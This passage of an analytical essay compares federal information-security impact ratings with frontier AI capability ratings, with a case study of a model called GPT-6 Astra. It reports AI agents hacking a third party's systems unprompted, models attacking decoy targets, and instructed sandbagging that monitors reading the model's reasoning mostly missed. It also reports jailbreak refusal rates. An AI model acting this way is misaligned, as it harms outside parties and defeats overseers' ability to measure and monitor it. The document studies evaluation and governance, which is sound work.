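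The counts cannot show whether the ratings are right. Three-quarters of the systems at Veterans Affairs were rated high-impact, and none were at the Social Security Administration. Their information may differ that much, or their officials may have judged similar harms differently. The two agencies may also have drawn system boundaries differently, since one reported 226 systems and the other only 21. GAO checked how reliably six agencies produced their figures and found the data good enough for its audit, but it did not rate the systems again.

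The clearest failure the 2015 audit found was that 254 systems had no category. Contractors ran 200 of them, and 197 of those belonged to the Energy Department. No published audit seems to measure how often agencies choose the wrong level. Such an audit would be difficult because an auditor would need to know the agency's work well enough to second-guess its judgement about harm. Stine and colleagues say that auditors should not use the provisional levels in SP 800-60 as a definitive checklist.

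General audits of agency security don't fill the gap. Inspectors general, the agencies' internal watchdogs, had to say whether each part of a security programme was in place, but the government had not defined what counted as a "yes". One told GAO that more than half of the listed attributes was enough, while another required 70 per cent. GAO concluded that their answers were not always comparable.

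There is even less evidence on cost. The 24 agencies reported spending $12.7 billion on cybersecurity in fiscal year 2014, but the total is broken down by activity, such as preventing attacks, rather than by impact level. Dividing each agency's spending by its number of systems gives about $0.7 million per system at Veterans Affairs and $2.8 million at the Social Security Administration. The systems probably differ greatly in size, so these averages don't show whether a higher rating raises or lowers costs. GAO's Greg Wilshusen said in an interview that 83 controls apply only to high-impact systems, but that figure measures extra requirements rather than extra spending.

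There also seems to be no good study comparing the high-water mark with an alternative, for instance by rating the same systems under FIPS 200 and CNSSI 1253 and tracking their costs and breaches. The case for the federal rule rests on its logic and long use rather than on measured results.

### What the remedies require

An agency can correct a rating only if it knows what information it has. It cannot move a file it has forgotten, or notice that two databases are dangerous together if nobody has listed one of them.

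Even well-run agencies struggle to keep track of their systems and the information in them. In *Audit of the EPA's Compliance with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2025), the Environmental Protection Agency's inspector general rated the agency's security programme for fiscal year 2024 at Level 4, meaning the agency measures how well its security works and uses the results to improve it. The agency reached that level on 30 of 37 metrics, but it still lacked a complete and accurate inventory of its information systems. This is one agency, and the finding concerns whole systems, which are much easier to count than the information types inside them.

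The agency also has to keep the parts separate once it has identified them. Putting the duty rosters and the hotel bills on different systems protects the informant only if an intruder cannot get into both. An intruder could still get both sets of records by using an administrator's password that works on both systems, or by reaching a nightly backup that copies them to the same place.

An agency can look for such links in a computer system by listing the accounts, connections and copies that lead to the investigative file and testing whether the barriers hold. There is no obvious equivalent check for a single ability inside an AI model.

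## Choosing what to rate, which capabilities to list and how to test them

A company that rates a frontier model has to decide what counts as the system, work out which abilities might be dangerous, and then test for them. Each piece of the federal procedure has a rough counterpart:

| Federal procedure | AI counterpart | Where the match is weak |
|---|---|---|
| System | Deployment | A thief can copy the weights and run them without the deployment's safeguards |
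| Information type | Capability domain | Nobody put the abilities in one domain at a time, and all of them share the same weights |
| Security objective: confidentiality, integrity or availability | Route to harm: misuse, theft or the model's own actions | The objectives describe damage to information, while the routes describe damage done with a capability |
| Impact level | Capability level, such as OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" | A capability level mixes severity with likelihood, and each domain has its own definition |
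| Control baseline | Safeguards required at that level | NIST has one list per level, while OpenAI's requirements also vary by domain |

FISMA's security objectives are the hardest part to apply to AI. They concern breaches of information, but a dangerous capability can do harm in three ways. A customer can misuse it, a thief can steal it along with the weights, or the model can use it without anyone asking. The third has already happened. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that AI agents taking a test of hacking ability compromised a third party's systems, in what the company calls the Hugging Face incident.

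An assessor could still fill in a grid, with a row for each domain and a column for each route. The columns would matter because making a pathogen from a model's instructions usually takes a person with a laboratory, whereas a model that can hack needs only a computer and a network connection.

The third column also depends on what the model is inclined to do. OpenAI built decoy targets to test whether its models would repeat the behaviour from the incident. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its production safeguards, went after the decoys in 56 per cent of runs. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did, although it is much better at hacking. A rating based on capability alone would rank Astra as more dangerous than Sol.

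### Rating the model or the deployment

A company can rate a model before adding safeguards, or rate a deployment with the safeguards in place. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (December 2023) provided for both, with one risk level before mitigation and another after. Under its replacement, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI rates capability without counting the safeguards, then judges in a separate report whether they reduce the risk enough for a particular deployment.

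Rating capabilities before accounting for safeguards is closer to FIPS 199, under which keeping an investigative file in a locked room doesn't lower the file's rating. It also suits decisions about securing the weights. Someone who steals the weights can leave out any filters and train the refusals away, so the level of security should depend on what the model can do without those safeguards.

OpenAI's deadlines roughly follow this logic. A model rated High needs security controls during development, but safeguards against misuse by customers can wait until release. A model rated Critical needs safeguards during development even if the company doesn't plan to release it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists encryption of the model's saved copies, tighter access to them, and monitoring that can alert staff to stop a task.

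A model tested "before safeguards" should still have tools, because an attacker would give it a command line and debugging software. Testing it without them would understate what a thief could get out of it. One of OpenAI's definitions of Critical cyber capability refers to a "tool-augmented model".

A rating made with safeguards in place is more useful for deciding on release, because customers have to use the model through its filters, identity checks and usage limits. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, argue that a risk rating should account for users' abilities and the setting in which they use the system, and they would let safeguards move a system into a lower tier. One deployment might then be acceptable for vetted security researchers and another for the public, which fits OpenAI's decision to limit Astra's most advanced hacking functions to a small group at first.

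This second rating is only as reliable as the safeguards. In OpenAI's tests with requests designed to defeat the refusals, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of harmful cyber requests, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got past the model's own refusals, though other layers might have stopped it. If someone finds a reliable way round all the layers, the rating after safeguards immediately becomes wrong, while the rating before safeguards stays the same.

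The two ratings are nearly the same when a company publishes the weights, since anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards. OpenAI treats releasing the weights, letting customers train the model further, and adding significant new features as reasons to reassess a model. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* focuses on models because many products are often built on a single large model. A company could rate that model once without safeguards, then rate each product with its safeguards in place.

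### Which capabilities get onto the list

OpenAI tracks a capability most closely if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** someone can trace a path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests can closely follow the capability's potential to cause that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
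- **Net new:** people could not already cause that harm, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

In April 2025, OpenAI put three domains on this list: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. It moved five other concerns, including "sandbagging" (when a model deliberately does badly on a test), to a second list for further research. It does not normally rate these as High or Critical.

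The measurability criterion has no equivalent in the federal procedure, and it can exclude a danger because nobody can test for it. OpenAI put nuclear and radiological weapons on its research list partly because outsiders cannot fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information. The company still trains its models to refuse to help with such weapons, but a rating based on the highest of its three tracked domains would not reflect an increase in nuclear ability.

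In symbols, the overall rating of a deployment D is

L(D) = max r(c), over all c in C

where C is the list of domains and r(c) is the rating in domain c. Taking a domain off the list can therefore lower the rating without any change in the model. When OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked domains in 2025, for instance, persuasive ability could no longer raise a maximum.

OpenAI now has a second list, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it announced in May to explain how its practices align with new laws in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). The older framework remains the foundation for managing its most serious risks. The new one covers cyberattack, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Its severity threshold is also lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident. OpenAI could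 therefore give the same model different overall ratings under the two frameworks.

The second list includes a domain with no levels. OpenAI has three levels for cyberattack but none yet for harmful manipulation, which it thinks companies may control better by monitoring use after release. Leaving manipulation blank in effect rates it low, but if an assessor assigns it the highest level out of caution, every model gets the highest overall rating. It would be more honest to report the highest level among the rated domains and name the unrated one beside it.

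When the overall rating is the highest rating in any domain, overlapping domains are much less of a problem than missing ones. If two domains both cover help with making a virus, counting that danger twice doesn't change the highest rating, though it would inflate a sum. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026), which surveyed 272 experts on 24 risks, had this kind of overlap. It notes that an AI that helps make a bioweapon plausibly belongs under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities".

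Some of the risks in that survey would not fit on any list of capabilities. The experts placed competitive dynamics, in which rival developers rush out unsafe systems, among the five most severe, but no test of a single model could measure a relationship among companies. Other risks go unlisted because companies don't look for them. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve companies they reviewed scored near zero on commitments to search for previously unknown risks. A company that tests only the domains it listed in advance can miss risks outside them, just as an agency that never checks its disks can miss forgotten files.

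### Whether "High" means the same thing in every domain

Taking the highest of several ratings makes sense only if the levels are comparable. FIPS 199 helps with this by using the same descriptions of harm for all information, so a high rating for medical records and one for sensor data both mean a severe or catastrophic effect. OpenAI has a general definition too: High capabilities significantly increase existing ways of causing severe harm, and Critical ones create a new way with no ready precedent. But the company applies a separate definition in each domain, and the required safeguards also differ:

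| Domain | A model is High if it can | Safeguards at High |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Security controls; misuse safeguards before external release |
| Cyberattack | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating them against reasonably well-protected targets | Security controls; misuse safeguards for external release; safeguards against the model's own misconduct for large-scale internal use |
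| AI self-improvement | Help as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Security controls |

It isn't obvious that the biological and self-improvement definitions describe equally dangerous capabilities. The first describes help with a weapon, while the second describes a productive assistant that would harm nobody directly but might be an early sign that AI research was speeding up beyond anyone's control.

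The safeguards also make a single "High" label hard to use. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, notes that only the cyber category triggers safeguards against misalignment, which is when a model acts against its developer's intentions. If the overall rating is High because of biology, a strict copy of the federal rule would still require those safeguards, because the federal rule has only one baseline for each level. Under OpenAI's rules, the company would have to check which domain produced the rating before deciding whether to add them.

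Taking the maximum requires only that the levels be ordered, but this is an advantage only when all the capabilities are rated on the same scale. Suppose a model is rated Critical for cyberattack and High for biology. Its overall rating comes from cyberattack, even if a High in biology would kill more people than a Critical in cyberattack. Someone therefore has to compare harms across domains as well as rank the levels within each one.

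Caputo and colleagues suggest expected harm, meaning the severity of a harm multiplied by its probability, as a common scale. A 1 per cent chance of 100,000 deaths and a 10 per cent chance of 10,000 deaths both come to 1,000 expected deaths, so they would share a tier if deaths were the only measure. They think this approach might suit cyberattacks, because there are already records of many incidents and small attacks will probably come before large ones. They are less hopeful about loss of control, where the possible outcomes vary enormously.

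A shared description of harm doesn't guarantee a shared scale. Saeri and colleagues' definition of catastrophic harm includes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of damage, or an authoritarian regime that nobody could remove. They acknowledge that these harms might not be equivalent, and that such a regime might be closer to 100 million deaths. FIPS 199 has a milder form of the same problem, since it puts major financial loss and loss of life at the same level.

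### When leading models reach the top level

OpenAI measures novices' gains in biology against the tools available in 2021, and researchers' productivity gains against their work in 2024. Because these baselines are fixed, more models will gradually reach the top levels as models improve. The EU's threshold for high-impact capabilities avoids this because it rises as the best models improve.

In September 2026, Astra became the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for cyberattack. The company rated it High for biological and chemical weapons and below High for self-improvement. If the overall rating is the highest of these, Astra is rated Critical, and so is any successor that keeps its hacking ability. If that successor could also help an expert design a dangerous new pathogen, its overall rating would not change, even though the new ability might well be the most important fact about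 it.

A company can still release a model that reaches the top level. OpenAI's 2025 framework required it to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the protections, then judged them sufficient and released the model. That is consistent with the rule, but the Critical rating alone does not show whether the company has paused work on a model or is selling it.

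Developers could add levels at the top or subdivide the existing ones, as RA-2(1) lets agencies do with high-impact systems. Google DeepMind (2025) did something similar in an April 2026 update, which added "Tracked Capability Levels" in certain domains. Extra levels help distinguish models, but adding them in only some domains makes a maximum over all domains harder to interpret.

Having many systems at the top rating might also weaken safeguards. OpenAI allows itself to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase overall risk, and announce it, and its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's. FIPS 199 has no such allowance, so an agency that holds an informant's name has to protect it even if other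 agencies protect theirs poorly.

### Turning a threshold into a test

Developers cannot safely let a novice try to make a biological weapon with a model's help, so they use substitute tests, such as questions about why a laboratory procedure failed. They choose in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached the threshold. OpenAI calls this score an indicative threshold. A group of OpenAI's leaders then weighs the results with other evidence, such as trials with human experts, and recommends a rating.

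OpenAI compared Astra with the High threshold for biology in four such tests. It set the indicative thresholds from the scores of human experts. Because Astra declined to answer some questions, the company also calculated what it would have scored if every refusal had been a correct answer:

| Test | Questions | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
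| Virology problems, some with images | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Little-known practical knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed three of the four tests with refusals counted as correct, and two on the unadjusted scores. OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution. The difference was the test of practical knowledge, where Astra got 38 of the 60 questions right and needed 48 to reach the threshold. The adjustment added 16 questions that it had refused or answered only in part, so the result depends on whether it could have answered at least ten of those correctly.

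Elicitation is supposed to remove this doubt. OpenAI tries to use the model's strongest settings, the best available supporting software, and a version that almost never refuses. If it plans to publish the weights, it also trains the model further on the dangerous task, as an attacker could. It still regards the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because a failure might mean only that the testers used the wrong prompt or stopped too early.

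A test's time limit can change its result. OpenAI asked Astra to break into a well-protected web browser, with up to 64 copies of the model working as assistants and no advice from the human experts supervising it. Astra first succeeded after 29 hours, so a one-day test would have recorded a failure. The version it broke into turned out to lack some of the usual protections, but after 12 more hours Astra had a working attack on the official release.

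The model might also underperform on purpose, which is called sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do this in tests, it could do so undetected. That doesn't show that it would do so uninstructed, but it makes a low score less reassuring. OpenAI's framework suggests that testers who encounter sandbagging should either find a way to overcome it or assume a cautious upper limit on the model's ability instead of trusting the score.

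Scores can also be too high. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test in which a model must turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI thinks the model may have benefited from seeing old flaws in its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then used a different one from memory. OpenAI also retired a biology test, partly because some earlier versions of the model had found a clue to the answers in the name of a computer setting.

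The "lower bound" applies to the model's ability on the test, under the conditions the testers chose. Whether that ability could lead to real harm is a separate inference. A model that can answer questions about failed experiments may not be able to guide a beginner through one. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI accepts that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them does not establish that it has.

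### The zone of ambiguity

Capability tests can fail to show whether a model is safe or dangerous. Anthropic (2026) called this problem a "zone of ambiguity" when it revised its safety policy in February. Its models had enough biological knowledge to pass most of the tests that the company could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those results were not enough to argue strongly that the risk was high.

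A better test would give people real laboratory work and compare those who have the model's help with those who don't. Anthropic supported an extensive trial of laboratory work, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish, so the company may have results only for an older model when it has to rate a new one.

Newer models do not score higher on every test, which makes it harder to judge what they can do from an older model's trial. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested Astra for OpenAI. Astra got the highest score SecureBio had recorded on one virology test, but did about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on a test about human pathogens and worse on another.

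OpenAI resolved a similar doubt about cyberattack much faster. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. By 1 September, it had concluded that the model met the threshold. Testers can attack a real browser in a laboratory and see within days whether the attack works. No biology test is both as quick and as close to the actual harm.

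Both companies have responded to uncertainty by applying the stricter safeguards. That is sensible, but if a model is rated by its highest score in any domain, one unresolved domain can determine the overall rating. "High" can mean either that testers demonstrated the danger or that they could not rule it out. Anthropic found that its own uncertainty left it with a weak case for persuading other companies and governments to act, and a label that hides the uncertainty would not strengthen that case.

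An assessor can reduce the confusion by recording which kind of "High" each rating is. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Schuett, Williams and colleagues) also recommends that developers check the validity of their tests and assess how close a model is to each threshold. Otherwise, a model just below a threshold would look the same as one far below it.

### How testing errors add up

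Because one domain can set the overall rating, one mistaken test can too. Suppose that none of a model's domains is really at High, and that each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. The 5 per cent is only an assumption, since there is no large collection of models whose true danger is known and against which developers could measure their tests. If errors in different domains are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm over k domains is

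1 − (1 − 0.05)^k

That comes to 14 per cent for three domains and 40 per cent for ten. A longer list protects against omissions, but it also causes more models to be rated High by mistake.

A missed danger works differently. Suppose that exactly one domain is really High and that its test has a 20 per cent chance of missing this. The figure is higher than the false-alarm rate because weak elicitation tends to hide ability. The overall rating is too low only if that test misses and none of the others gives a false alarm, which has a probability of

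0.20 × (1 − 0.05)^(k − 1)

| Domains tested | At least one false alarm, when no domain is High | Overall rating too low, when one domain is High |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% |
| 3 | 14% | 18% |
| 10 | 40% | 13% |

The test of the dangerous domain misses the danger 20 per cent of the time, however long the list is. The last column seems to improve as the list grows only because a false alarm in another domain sometimes produces the right overall rating. If a company overlooks a real biological danger and wrongly reports a cyber danger, its model is correctly rated High overall, but its filters may be looking for the wrong requests.

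If three domains are really High, the overall rating would be too low only if all three tests missed and no other domain was wrongly rated High. The chance that all three miss is 0.20³, or 0.8 per cent, but the chance that at least one misses is 49 per cent. A developer could therefore get the overall rating right nearly every time and still overlook a danger in about half of its assessments.

Errors in different domains are probably not independent, because the same team often tests every domain with the same model settings and software. If false alarms always occurred together, the chance of at least one would stay at 5 per cent for any number of domains. Correlation therefore makes false alarms less of a problem for the overall rating, but it makes missed dangers worse.

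For example, suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a shared fault, such as poor supporting software or a model that is sandbagging, spoils every test. Otherwise, each test independently misses about 11 per cent of the time. Each test still has a total miss rate of 20 per cent, but the chance that all three miss rises from 0.8 per cent to about 10 per cent, almost entirely because of the shared fault. Adding a fourth or fifth test with the same set-up would hardly reduce that chance.

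Developers could reduce false alarms by requiring higher scores before they raise a rating. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5 per cent over ten independent domains, each test would need a rate of about 0.5 per cent, and tests that strict would miss more real dangers. Developers could also give a slower second test to the models flagged by the first. If the second test repeated only a fifth of the false alarms, the rate per domain would fall from 5 to 1 per cent, and the overall rate from 40 to about 10 per cent. But if it also cleared one in ten of the real dangers that the first test had caught, the miss rate would rise from 20 to 28 per cent.

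Separate teams using different methods protect better against shared faults. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, found that it solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, but found no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own experts gave the model many hours and dozens of assistants, and it broke into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. If OpenAI had relied on Irregular's tests alone, it might have rated Astra one level too low.

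## One overall rating or a separate rating for each danger

OpenAI has tried both approaches. In December 2023 it adopted a rule that, like FISMA's high-water mark, set each model's overall rating to its highest rating in any domain. In April 2025 it dropped the overall rating and attached separate safeguards to each domain. It kept testing for many of the same dangers, so its models show how much the choice matters.

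### OpenAI's first rule

OpenAI (2023) tracked four domains: cyberattack; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy, which covered a model's ability to act, copy itself or do AI research without human direction. It defined four levels in each domain and admitted that its thresholds were speculative. Two of the scales looked roughly like this:

| Level | Cyberattack | Persuasion |
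|---|---|---|
| Low | Helps attackers only with side tasks such as translation | As persuasive as a low-quality article |
| Medium | Makes attackers much faster at key tasks, for example twice as fast | As persuasive as a typical op-ed or a conversation with a random person |
| High | Develops valuable attacks on hardened targets by itself | As persuasive as someone who can shift opinion across a whole country |
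| Critical | Exploits unknown flaws of every severity in all software, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | Able to get almost anyone to act against their own interest |

OpenAI planned to score each model without safeguards and again with them, and the rule took a maximum each time. If r₀(c) is a model's level in domain c without safeguards, and r₁(c) is its level with them, then

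L₀ = max r₀(c) and L₁ = max r₁(c), over all four domains

The two results controlled different decisions:

- If L₀ was high or critical, OpenAI had to harden its security so that nobody could steal the model and run it without safeguards.
- OpenAI could release the model only if L₁ was medium or low.
- It could develop the model further only if L₁ was high or below.

The two maxima could come from different domains. Suppose a model was critical for cyberattack and medium for persuasion, and its safeguards reduced the cyber rating to low but left the persuasion rating at medium. L₀ would be critical because of cyberattack, and L₁ would be medium because of persuasion. OpenAI would have to guard the weights closely but could release the model.

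OpenAI let any one domain trigger these duties because abilities in different domains do not necessarily improve at the same rate. A company that waited for all four to rise would act too late on the fastest-improving one. OpenAI also wrote that it had grouped the risks partly for convenience and that the domains were likely to interact. Using the highest rating did not account for those interactions.

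### GPT-4o's medium rating

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) has a worked example of the rule. GPT-4o was a general-purpose model that could handle text, images and speech. OpenAI rated it as follows before safeguards:

| Domain | Main evidence | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | With ten attempts at each task, it solved 19% of high-school hacking problems, none at college level and 1% at professional level | Low |
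| Biological threats | It did not help experts and novices enough with questions about creating a threat | Low |
| Persuasion | Its text was more persuasive than professional writing in three of twelve comparisons, though not overall | Medium |
| Model autonomy | It completed none of 100 trials of tasks related to copying itself and acquiring resources | Low |

The highest of these ratings is medium, so OpenAI rated the whole model medium. The persuasion rating was itself the higher of two ratings, one for text and one for speech. OpenAI rated speech low after a study with more than 3,800 participants found that GPT-4o's audio clips had 78 per cent of the effect of human ones and its spoken conversations 65 per cent. Only text reached medium, and OpenAI called that result borderline. Three comparisons about political opinions therefore strongly influenced the overall rating of a model that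 could also write software and discuss virology.

If persuasion had not been on the list, the same results would have made GPT-4o low overall. That would not have changed what OpenAI could do with it, because the 2023 rule allowed the company to release both low and medium models. Removing persuasion would have mattered more for a model that was high for persuasion and medium elsewhere. OpenAI would have had to secure that model and bring its persuasion rating down before release only because persuasion was on the list.

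### What OpenAI changed in 2025

OpenAI removed persuasion from the list in April 2025. It argued that many problems with AI persuasion need society-wide solutions, and that persuasion did not meet its new criteria for severe harm. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through its usage rules, such as a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and by investigating misuse.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objected that a risk may need a response from society and still be the developer's responsibility. He pointed to OpenAI's 2023 description of critical persuasion, the ability to get almost anyone to act against their own interest. A model that could do this would plainly be dangerous, even if others also had to respond. The objection seems right about a model at that level, though GPT-4o was far below it.

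The company also split its model autonomy category. AI self-improvement remained a tracked domain, while long-range autonomy and the ability to survive and replicate moved to the research list. A model that could copy itself onto other computers but was poor at AI research might have been rated Critical in 2023, yet could be rated below High in every tracked domain in 2025.

OpenAI removed the "low" and "medium" levels, saying they had played no operational part in its work. It kept only High and Critical, which it described as thresholds that map to specific commitments. With only these two levels, GPT-4o would have been below High in every tracked domain.

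Removing "medium" also removed the old ceiling on releases. Fortune (2025) contrasted the new rules with OpenAI's earlier position that it would not release a model that presented more than a medium risk. That ceiling applied to the rating with safeguards, so even in 2023 OpenAI could release a model with high abilities if safeguards brought its rating down to medium. Under the 2025 rules, OpenAI no longer had to show that the safeguarded model scored medium or below. Instead, its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, had to judge whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI's leadership could accept or reject the group's recommendation.

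The new test is more realistic in one respect, because monitoring and identity checks can make a model's abilities hard to misuse without changing them, and a second set of ability scores would be a clumsy way to describe this. But "sufficiently" is much harder for an outsider to check than "medium". The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* said the general directions for misuse safeguards were fine, but that it was very unclear how much assurance would be enough.

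OpenAI's 2025 rules track three domains with three possible results in each (below High, High and Critical), so a model can have 27 rating profiles, as many as there are security categories under FIPS 199. The rules keep the distinctions that FIPS 200 discards, much as CNSSI 1253 does for national security systems.

### Anthropic's levels and the European code

Anthropic has also moved away from a single level for each model. Under its 2023 policy, one dangerous ability was enough to put a model in the third level, so that policy too rated a model by its most dangerous ability.

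In October 2024 Anthropic changed its AI Safety Levels from grades for models to standards for safeguards, with separate standards for security and deployment. A model could then need a stricter standard for one than for the other. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied the third-level standards as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model would help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The measures it added to the product were aimed narrowly at those weapons, and people using the model for other tasks were not supposed to notice them.

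Under the policy it adopted in February 2026, Anthropic publishes Risk Reports that describe how a model's abilities, the ways it could cause harm and the safeguards against them fit together, and that assess the overall level of risk. This format suits a company in what Anthropic called a "zone of ambiguity", because the company can explain its uncertainty in a written judgement, which it could not do by assigning a level alone. The format also makes it harder to say in advance which result would stop a release.

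The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires developers to decide both whether each systemic risk they have identified is acceptable and whether the overall systemic risk is acceptable. Every signatory must assess the same four risks that OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers. The code does not prescribe a formula, such as taking the maximum, for combining the separate risks into the overall one.

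To meet the code, OpenAI reviews the risk tier in each category, adds safety margins, and considers whether the remaining risk is acceptable given the safeguards. It then records its reasons, including foreseeable conditions under which they might stop being valid. The framework has no rule for combining the categories, so OpenAI decides the overall risk by judgement.

Under the code, a developer that uses tiers should also define at least one that its model has not reached. This could soon be a problem for cyberattack, because OpenAI's public framework stops at Tier 3, which has the same description as Critical in the company's other framework. Once a model meets that description, OpenAI seems to need a fourth tier or some other way of deciding what is acceptable.

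### What can be said for each form of rating

An overall rating gives everyone the same clear trigger. A board member who knows nothing about virology can check whether a company has released a model rated above medium. A low rating for one danger cannot offset a high rating for another, and a regulator can compare twenty models in a single column.

But most of these advantages do not require an overall rating. OpenAI's 2025 rules have a trigger in every domain, so a good result in biology does not relax the safeguards for cyberattack. Only the easy comparison between models is lost, and that comparison was partly misleading. If one model is Critical for cyberattack and another is Critical for biology, taking the maximum gives them the same overall rating, although they endanger different people and need different safeguards.

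The argument for rating each danger separately is that safeguards work against particular dangers. A filter that blocks questions about nerve agents will not stop a model from breaking into a bank's computers. Even while OpenAI set a model's overall rating at its highest domain rating, it wrote in 2023 that separate domains would allow more tailored measures and reduce the need for broad, disruptive ones. Under one overall rating, a company would have to either strengthen every filter because of the most dangerous domain or look up the separate ratings anyway.

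But a company cannot divide all of its safeguards by domain. The high-water mark is the correct rule for protecting weights, because anyone who steals them gets all of the model's capabilities, from biology to hacking. The security around the weights has to match the most dangerous capability, just as a shared office computer has to be secured for the most sensitive file on it.

A profile also makes models harder to compare. A new model is clearly more dangerous than an old one if it is at least as dangerous in every domain and more dangerous in one. But if it is better at hacking and worse at biology, the profile alone can't show which model is more dangerous. A profile can also miss dangers that come from combining capabilities across domains, as a maximum can, because it rates each domain separately.

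People making an overall judgement can at least look for those dangers and consider a narrowly failed test, a safeguard that covers two domains, or an ability that becomes worrying only because of another one. No fixed formula for combining levels will cover all of these cases.

The company makes this judgement itself, which makes it hard to check. An outsider can take the highest of three published ratings and get the company's answer, but cannot reproduce the deliberations of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. That group sends its recommendation to leaders who also want to sell the model, although a board committee oversees them. Two honest groups could disagree about the same evidence, and it would be difficult to show that either had broken a rule. Publishing the reasons helps, especially if the company must also say what would change its mind, because others can then hold it to account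 if that happens.

A company can combine all three. It could use the highest rating to set the security of the weights, the profile to choose filters and monitoring, and judgement to decide on release. It would be safest to let judgement add requirements but not remove any that the ratings had triggered. The power-plant managers in NIST's example used judgement to add protection when they raised a rating that the arithmetic had left too low.

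### GPT-6 Astra's profile

GPT-6 Astra is a good test of these rules because OpenAI gave it a different rating in each tracked domain: Critical for cyberattack, High for biological and chemical weapons, and below High for self-improvement.

The cyber rating rests partly on the browser attack. Astra also found previously unknown flaws in the core of a hardened operating system and used one to gain higher privileges, all within 12 hours.

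The High rating for biology is a precaution, and further laboratory studies could change it. Astra was below the company's provisional marks on all four of its current tests for Critical ability. OpenAI ran some of them on a version that rarely refuses as well, and the table has the better score where there were two:

| What Astra had to predict | Best score | Mark that would suggest Critical |
|---|---|---|
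| Whether altered virus shells would package properly | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| How single changes affect a human protein | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Which animals' receptors let bat coronaviruses enter cells | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Which mutations would appear as a virus and its host evolved (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

The model came fairly close to the mark on one test and fell well short on the others. The marks are uncertain. OpenAI described them as difficult to set and based three of them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. The tasks are also not weapons work, and one involves viruses that infect only bacteria. Still, the results are the best available evidence of how far Astra is from the next level in biology, and an overall rating of Critical would hide that evidence.

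To test self-improvement, OpenAI gave Astra 41 real bugs from its own research experiments that had taken experienced staff hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78 per cent, which was also below the threshold OpenAI had chosen to indicate High ability.

One gap in the profile is loss of control, which OpenAI includes in its *Frontier Governance Framework* but does not rate as a domain under the 2025 rules. Part of the framework's second tier for this risk is the ability to reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read the model's reasoning. When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag and hide it, a monitor that read its reasoning caught less than 11 per cent of cases, compared with nearly all for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, Astra had to secretly solve long mathematics problems while writing software, and a monitor that could see everything caught it every time.

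The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found a similar pattern. Astra followed an instruction about what its written reasoning should contain in 93 per cent of samples, compared with 48 per cent for Sol. Without writing out any reasoning, Astra could also solve mathematics problems that take people about 31 minutes, compared with under four minutes for Sol. The institute had limited time and did not test whether Astra evades monitors. It also warned that the 31-minute figure might be inflated because Astra may have seen some of the problems before. This evidence is too mixed to settle a level, but it concerns a serious danger that someone who read only the three ratings would miss.

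### Astra under three rules

If the overall rating is simply the highest rating for any danger, Astra's cyber result makes it Critical overall. If a regulator copied the federal system exactly, with one baseline for each level, OpenAI would have to apply Critical safeguards in biology and self-improvement as well. In biology that would mean preparing for experts trying to design a new pathogen, although the tests suggest that Astra cannot yet help them enough. The extra safeguards might be prudent, but the cyber result would be a strange reason to apply them.

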